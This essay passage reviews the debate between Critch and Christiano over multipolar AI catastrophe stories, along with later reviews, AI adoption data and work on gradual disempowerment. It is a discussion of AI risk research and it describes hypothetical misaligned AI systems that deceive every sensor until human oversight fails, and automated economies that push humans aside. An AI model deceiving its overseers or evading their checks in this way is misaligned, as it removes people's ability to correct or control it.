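The first three reasons show that a field can be worth joining even if companies will fund it later. They apply at least as well to cooperation research, which had fewer people working on it. The fourth applies only to alignment and weakens Critch's argument much more, because in his story the board stays happy with its automated chief executive until disaster comes.

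They also disagreed about how alignment research affects the systems that companies release. In the 2020 comments, Critch assumed that companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough. If they require a reliability score of 5 (the numbers here are only illustrative), better methods get a system to 5 sooner but don't make the released product more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies might look at the sum of reliability and speed. If they release at a total of 10, a method that raises reliability from 4 to 6 lets them release at a speed of 4 instead of 6, and the product is safer. Critch disagreed because he thought reliability dominated these decisions.

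Critch expected companies to fund alignment only until their systems were reliable enough to protect their competitive positions. This weakens his argument that new researchers should work on more neglected problems. If companies stop well below the level of alignment humanity needs, someone else has to fund the rest.

Critch proposed raising the threshold by talking to governments and inventing technology that promotes cooperation. He admitted that easier alignment would make the trade-off less tempting, and that having better alignment methods on any given release date would be good. A stricter threshold is also easier to enforce if companies know how to meet it. Neither Critch nor Christiano expected a comment thread to settle how alignment research changes release dates, partly because non-disclosure agreements cover much of what companies plan.

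### Could aligned AI work out how to cooperate?

Vanessa Kosoy tried to reconstruct Critch's case for cooperation research. In her reconstruction, making an AI system more aligned makes it somewhat less capable. Under competition, systems that cannot cooperate must give up alignment or go out of business, which leads to catastrophe. Cooperative systems could make deals that let all of them stay aligned. Because such deals are profitable, companies would choose cooperative AI once someone worked out how to build it. Regulation would then be fairly easy to promote, since only an irrational company would want to deploy uncooperative AI.

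Kosoy saw merit in this argument but thought that alignment might make the research unnecessary. People with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to modify themselves to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought solving single-single alignment could plausibly solve cooperation too, but she wanted more research on the question. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives would not propose a way to coordinate and start negotiating.

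Another problem with her reconstruction is that if cooperative AI is so profitable, companies have a reason to pay for it, just as Critch expected them to pay for alignment. The argument that the work is neglected is stronger for agreements that protect people outside the deal, since the parties have less reason to fund those.

Carl Shulman was sceptical of multi-agent reinforcement learning for a similar reason, since aligned systems could do such research themselves once they were smart enough. Critch had already called it "a terrible idea" in 2020 to leave questions of social choice to future AI, arguing that people who had not studied those questions would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. That is a good reason for some people to study social choice, but not necessarily for most newcomers, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it.

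The commenter who described the well-meaning but overconfident military systems argued more specifically that leaders need to know whether their systems can handle conflict before they delegate to them. Leaders may find out only if research on cooperation has already produced realistic simulations, tools for seeing how one AI system reasons about another, and norms for resolving conflicts.

Shulman thought that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between humans who are still developing AI and have no aligned superhuman negotiator to help them. This is another reason to start work on cooperation now, but mostly on treaties and institutions, which Christiano also preferred to multi-agent learning and computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano underestimated how much technical work could help human institutions. He gave the example of blockchain technology,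 a technical insight that had led to self-executing contracts and changed how some people cooperate. He did not claim that blockchains would save the world, and the example shows only that such inventions are possible.

### The same catastrophe as an alignment failure

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier and which Critch's post reminded him to share. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the objective used in training captures what people want, and *inner alignment* concerns whether the system adopts that objective. In Christiano's story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. People keep improving their sensors and checks so that AI systems cannot win approval by faking good results. This works for a while, but human oversight cannot keep up as AI does more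 of the work. Eventually the systems can deceive every sensor, and humans are dead or powerless.

Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He put the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The ending resembles the Production Web, but Christiano told Critch that every machine in his story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help humans but failing because of how the machines interact.

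One commenter drew a practical disagreement from the two stories. Critch's remedies make most sense if society can control imperfectly aligned systems through constant vigilance, including less competition, better institutions and close monitoring. In Christiano's story, people try this and it fails after a while. The commenter thought Christiano would nearly always consider it easier to fix the original misalignment, whereas Critch thought better oversight was sometimes more realistic. Neither story settles this, because each author chose whether vigilance would work.

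Shah covered both stories in his newsletter on 14 April 2021 and found them similar and plausible. He thought each needed both a coordination failure and an alignment failure, so solving either problem, or greatly reducing it, would make the story implausible. His best guess was that a person's interest in a topic matters more than which of the two they choose. For technical research, he slightly favored intent alignment, all else being equal. His earlier comments on Critch's essay help explain this preference, since he had estimated a 10% risk of an existentially bad alignment failure without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future, but was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope.

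Critch strongly agreed that personal interest matters more. He wondered whether to just ask people to encourage work on both problems, and Christiano thought that would probably meet less resistance. Christiano said that advising new researchers against making alignment easier sounds much like advising them not to work on it. He worried less about his own job than about students at Critch's research centre hearing this advice.

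By the end of their dispute, Critch and Christiano agreed that success would take both good cooperation and good alignment. They also agreed that better cooperation helps people solve problems but brings future problems sooner. Both thought improving cooperation was better on balance than giving humans bigger brains, but worse than making people's beliefs more accurate. Critch added that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, such as the belief that others will refuse to cooperate.

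Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much would have to be given up to preserve human values, and about whether Critch's preferred technical fields would improve coordination more than direct work on institutions would. Critch still thought coordination among AI systems was a distinctive problem, while Christiano thought it was very similar to coordination among humans. Both hoped junior researchers would read the exchange and make a better decision for themselves about what to work on.

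## The 2021 Review and later judgements of the post

Almost two years after Critch published the post, LessWrong's users judged it again in the site's annual Review. Users first vote to nominate posts from an earlier year, then write reviews, and finally vote on the posts that have at least one review. In *The 2021 Review Phase*, the organiser, who posts as Raemon, asked reviewers whether the nominated posts were good, how to improve them and how they fitted together. Raemon especially wanted new facts, rebuttals of key arguments and accounts of specific times a post had helped someone. One of Raemon's original aims was to find out whether the LessWrong team's work on the site was leading to more intellectual progress.

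Users nominated 452 posts from 2021, and 149 of them received a review. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted. Critch's post came 20th (it is number 19 on the published list, which starts at 0), and Christiano's companion story came 18th. Voters could rate a post as good, important or extremely important, or vote against it, but they didn't have to say whether its argument was sound. The ballot also mixed very different kinds of writing, including a guide to signing up for cryonics, which came 14th, and an essay on why trees are not a single evolutionary group, which came 21st.

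Critch and Christiano each won $400 for their stories. Raemon explains in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* that the awards relied mainly on a weighted score, in which votes from users with at least 1,000 karma (points from other users' votes) counted three times as much as everyone else's. Two posts stood out and earned $800 each, and eight more earned $600 each. Below them, Raemon saw a smooth decline in scores and chose the 17 winners of $400 by eye, so the two places between Critch and Christiano mean very little.

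The vote shows that regular users of the site thought both stories were worth keeping. It doesn't settle which man was right about the cause of the catastrophe, because a voter could value both stories without choosing between them.

### Shimi's review and a dissent

Critch's profile page on the site lists 64 comments on the post and one review. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote the review, and Raemon reprinted it in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. Shimi considered the post one of the most important ever written about AI timelines and doom. He thought it showed that an AI catastrophe does not require an agent to take over the world, a point that people with a "rationalist mindset" easily miss. He also liked its connection to sociology. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* borrows the concept of a *field*, a social space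 in which the surrounding structure explains people's behavior better than free choice or chance does. Critch summarizes that mechanisms cause fields, which cause RAAPs.

Shimi did not think the insight was new. He found it in the work of Eric Drexler, whose *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS) describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. But Shimi called CAIS "completely unreadable" and said this was why no one had cared about it. He valued Critch's post because it was well written and gave short, fairly minimal examples. He had made everyone he mentored on alignment read and study the post, and planned to continue, although most AI risk scenarios did not convince him. Shimi's review won $75.

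In praising the post, Shimi claimed more than Critch had. Shimi wrote that the problem "is not about agency" and appears even in a purely structural setting. Critch had presented the agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations as complementary, and had accepted Christiano's description of the companies as misaligned. Because the companies in Critch's stories are misaligned, the stories can't show what would happen if structure were the only problem.

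In a comment on the review, one user agreed that the post was well written and proved that some important problems have nothing to do with agency. But the user thought the biggest problems do concern agency, as Kosoy and Christiano had argued, and called the post a distraction from them. Shimi and this user disagreed about how much of the total risk is structural, but neither gave an estimate. Critch's 2021 estimates for a race between cultures and for a unipolar takeover are still the only numbers in the debate that bear directly on this question.

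Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster whose *What 2026 looks like* came ninth in the same vote. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AI systems. About ten minds would decide almost everything, and nobody can yet choose their values because alignment is unsolved. This future could be multipolar, since several companies might share power, but it would not be agent-agnostic, because the result would depend heavily on which ten minds were in charge.

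### How far the Review tested the argument

In January 2023, while the Review was under way, one of its creators proposed using it as a trial run for something like peer review in alignment research. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts that year. Rohin Shah was not optimistic, because he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing, and he would find comments on the details more useful. He also said that reviewers would have to be more competent than authors to fix the field's problems. Another participant replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from authors. Shah agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many errors.

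The exchange about Critch's post fits Shah's prediction quite well. Both Shimi and the dissenting user wrote almost entirely about importance. No one in the Review examined Critch's post as closely as Shimi had examined another post in 2021, when he and two colleagues reviewed Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which is about what much more computing power could achieve. They briefly checked one of its main references and concluded that the expected growth in computing power depended on hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo wanted to avoid relying on software breakthroughs.

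The best test of the argument was therefore the 2021 comment thread, where Critch had to answer questions about particular decisions by particular companies. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought it generally plausible for comments to provide detailed criticism soon after publication and for the Review to judge the big picture two years later. But the Review did not require voters to read the thread, and the ranking doesn't show whether Christiano's objections changed anyone's vote.

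### Do firms always choose the most efficient option?

Shimi made one specific criticism when a reader asked which parts of the post he found imperfect. He said that almost all the scenarios assume a significant part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and does so. But large companies can often survive for a long time without being efficient, and customers may object to a change. Shimi expected that Critch could deal with most of these factors by working on the scenarios further.

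American businesses were adopting AI fairly gradually in 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Kent Applied, a consultancy, gives a later national figure of 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average of 40.7% for the largest firms over the six surveys up to the Bureau's October release. These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only "in producing goods or services".

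The share of businesses using AI is a poor measure of how much of the economy uses it, since most businesses are small. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. All these surveys count a firm as a user even if it uses AI far less than the firms in Critch's stories, which hand their management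 to software.

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests an alternative to Shimi's view that firms are slow to do what is efficient, at least for the years it covers. If AI had barely changed productivity at most firms, then rivals that ignored it gave up very little and faced no competitive pressure to adopt it. Critch's control loop would start to work only once automated firms were clearly faster or cheaper. A fairer test would be to study an industry where that has already happened and check whether the slower firms lost orders, and how long they survived anyway.

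The Production Web also needs only enough automated firms, in the right industries, to supply each other. In May 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau found above-average AI use in information (39.7%) and in finance and insurance (33.9%), and about 14% in retail. Critch's closed network starts with materials, real estate, construction and utilities, where firms must also automate physical work.

Slow adoption mainly affects how quickly the stories would unfold. It gives regulators, boards and voters more time to notice a problem, which supports Carl Shulman's argument that governments would step in. It doesn't test the ending, because no adoption survey can show whether an economy that had already automated nearly everything would keep providing food and air for people.

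### What Critch kept and what he changed

Critch and Stuart Russell retold the Production Web in their 2023 taxonomy, which classifies risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to a harm, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. They placed the Production Web in the category where responsibility is so diffuse that nobody in particular is accountable. This keeps the part of the 2021 post that people found easiest to accept and avoids much of the quarrel with Christiano, since a harm can lack a responsible party whether or not the AI systems involved are misaligned. The classification is less informative about robustness.

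In October 2024 Critch published *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He still worried that the economy could gradually stop needing people, which he now called industrial dehumanisation. But his response had changed since 2021, when he urged researchers to study bargaining and cooperation among AI systems. He was now working on AI for healthcare, partly because that industry's business is keeping humans alive and well.

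Critch's remedy is more concrete than the original post's advice to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level". A large, productive health industry would give part of the automated economy a direct reason to understand human needs. But if people have nothing left to trade, as Critch and Krueger feared in ARCHES, health companies will lose customers just as restaurants would, unless governments or the owners of the machines pay for treatment. The remedy therefore works best alongside some arrangement that keeps income or political power with humans.

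### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea well beyond the economy. It cited Critch and Russell's taxonomy, and one of its six authors, David Krueger, had written ARCHES with Critch. The argument also appeared as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, so it reached an audience far outside LessWrong.

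Their argument starts with the reasons large institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control. Institutions also depend on human participation. A firm needs workers, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. People's influence over culture also weakens as AI systems produce more of what they read and watch. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape politics.

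Competition matters here as it does in the Production Web, since firms and states that insist on human involvement may fall behind. But Critch's stories end with the physical destruction of what humans need to live, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survived. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Christiano's imagined savers, who lose part of their share while their wealth grows thousands of times over, would be only relatively disempowered.

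The broader definition makes the argument easier to defend, because nobody has to explain why the companies use up the oxygen. It also partly answers Christiano's question about why aligned firms would stop serving their shareholders. They might not stop, but workers and citizens who own no shares could still lose their bargaining power while every AI system faithfully served its owner. The owners, however, would still be in control. Dependence on human labour explains how most people could lose influence much better than it explains how everyone could. To explain how owners could lose it too, the argument still needs misaligned systems or competition severe enough to make owners give up control.

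*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, proposes an earlier stage in the process, since people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone, and their work expresses systematically different values, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values even though a person took part in all of it. This resembles the subculture A' in Critch's reply to Christiano, but it is easier to test than Critch's version because researchers can compare what people produce with and without AI assistance. It still depends on the assisted teams winning because they are more efficient, so Shimi's criticism applies too.

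### Resistance and treaties

The most direct criticism of these gradual scenarios comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both treat technology as the main force in history and people as nearly passive, and that both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. Jedlička also objects that society in these scenarios slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict and organised resistance.

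Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does. A bank run is the standard example. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in social life before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

This criticism also applies to Critch's post and casts doubt on the robustness of the process. If opposition grows as automation spreads, competition may not be strong enough to put the process back on course. Version 1c of the Production Web is less vulnerable to this criticism than the others because it includes some opposition, but the opponents apparently give up once their governments fail them. Critch never considers strikes, sabotage, new political parties or a government that accepts lower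 growth because its voters demand it.

Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that events would follow a single path, but not to expect that they would end well. Conflict over AI could slow automation, or it could push rival states to automate faster. Jedlička accepts this, and even suggests that the reaction to AI might cause the most serious disruption. The criticism counts more against Critch's confidence that one can predict the outcome without knowing the details than against his claim that it could be terrible.

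Others doubt that the groups that keep human values would lose the competition. Replying to a more recent version of that worry, one LessWrong commenter argued that if people can align superintelligent AI, they should also be able to coordinate. The commenter pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. The commenter also asked how a ruthless coalition could simply outcompete its rival if each could destroy the world with nuclear weapons.

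A treaty of this kind would address Critch's worry about two great powers much better than his worry about thousands of companies, unless the powers also used it to restrain the companies within their borders. Whether it helps also depends on what the negotiators want, because misaligned systems could use the same method to protect an agreement among themselves at the expense of the people they were supposed to represent.
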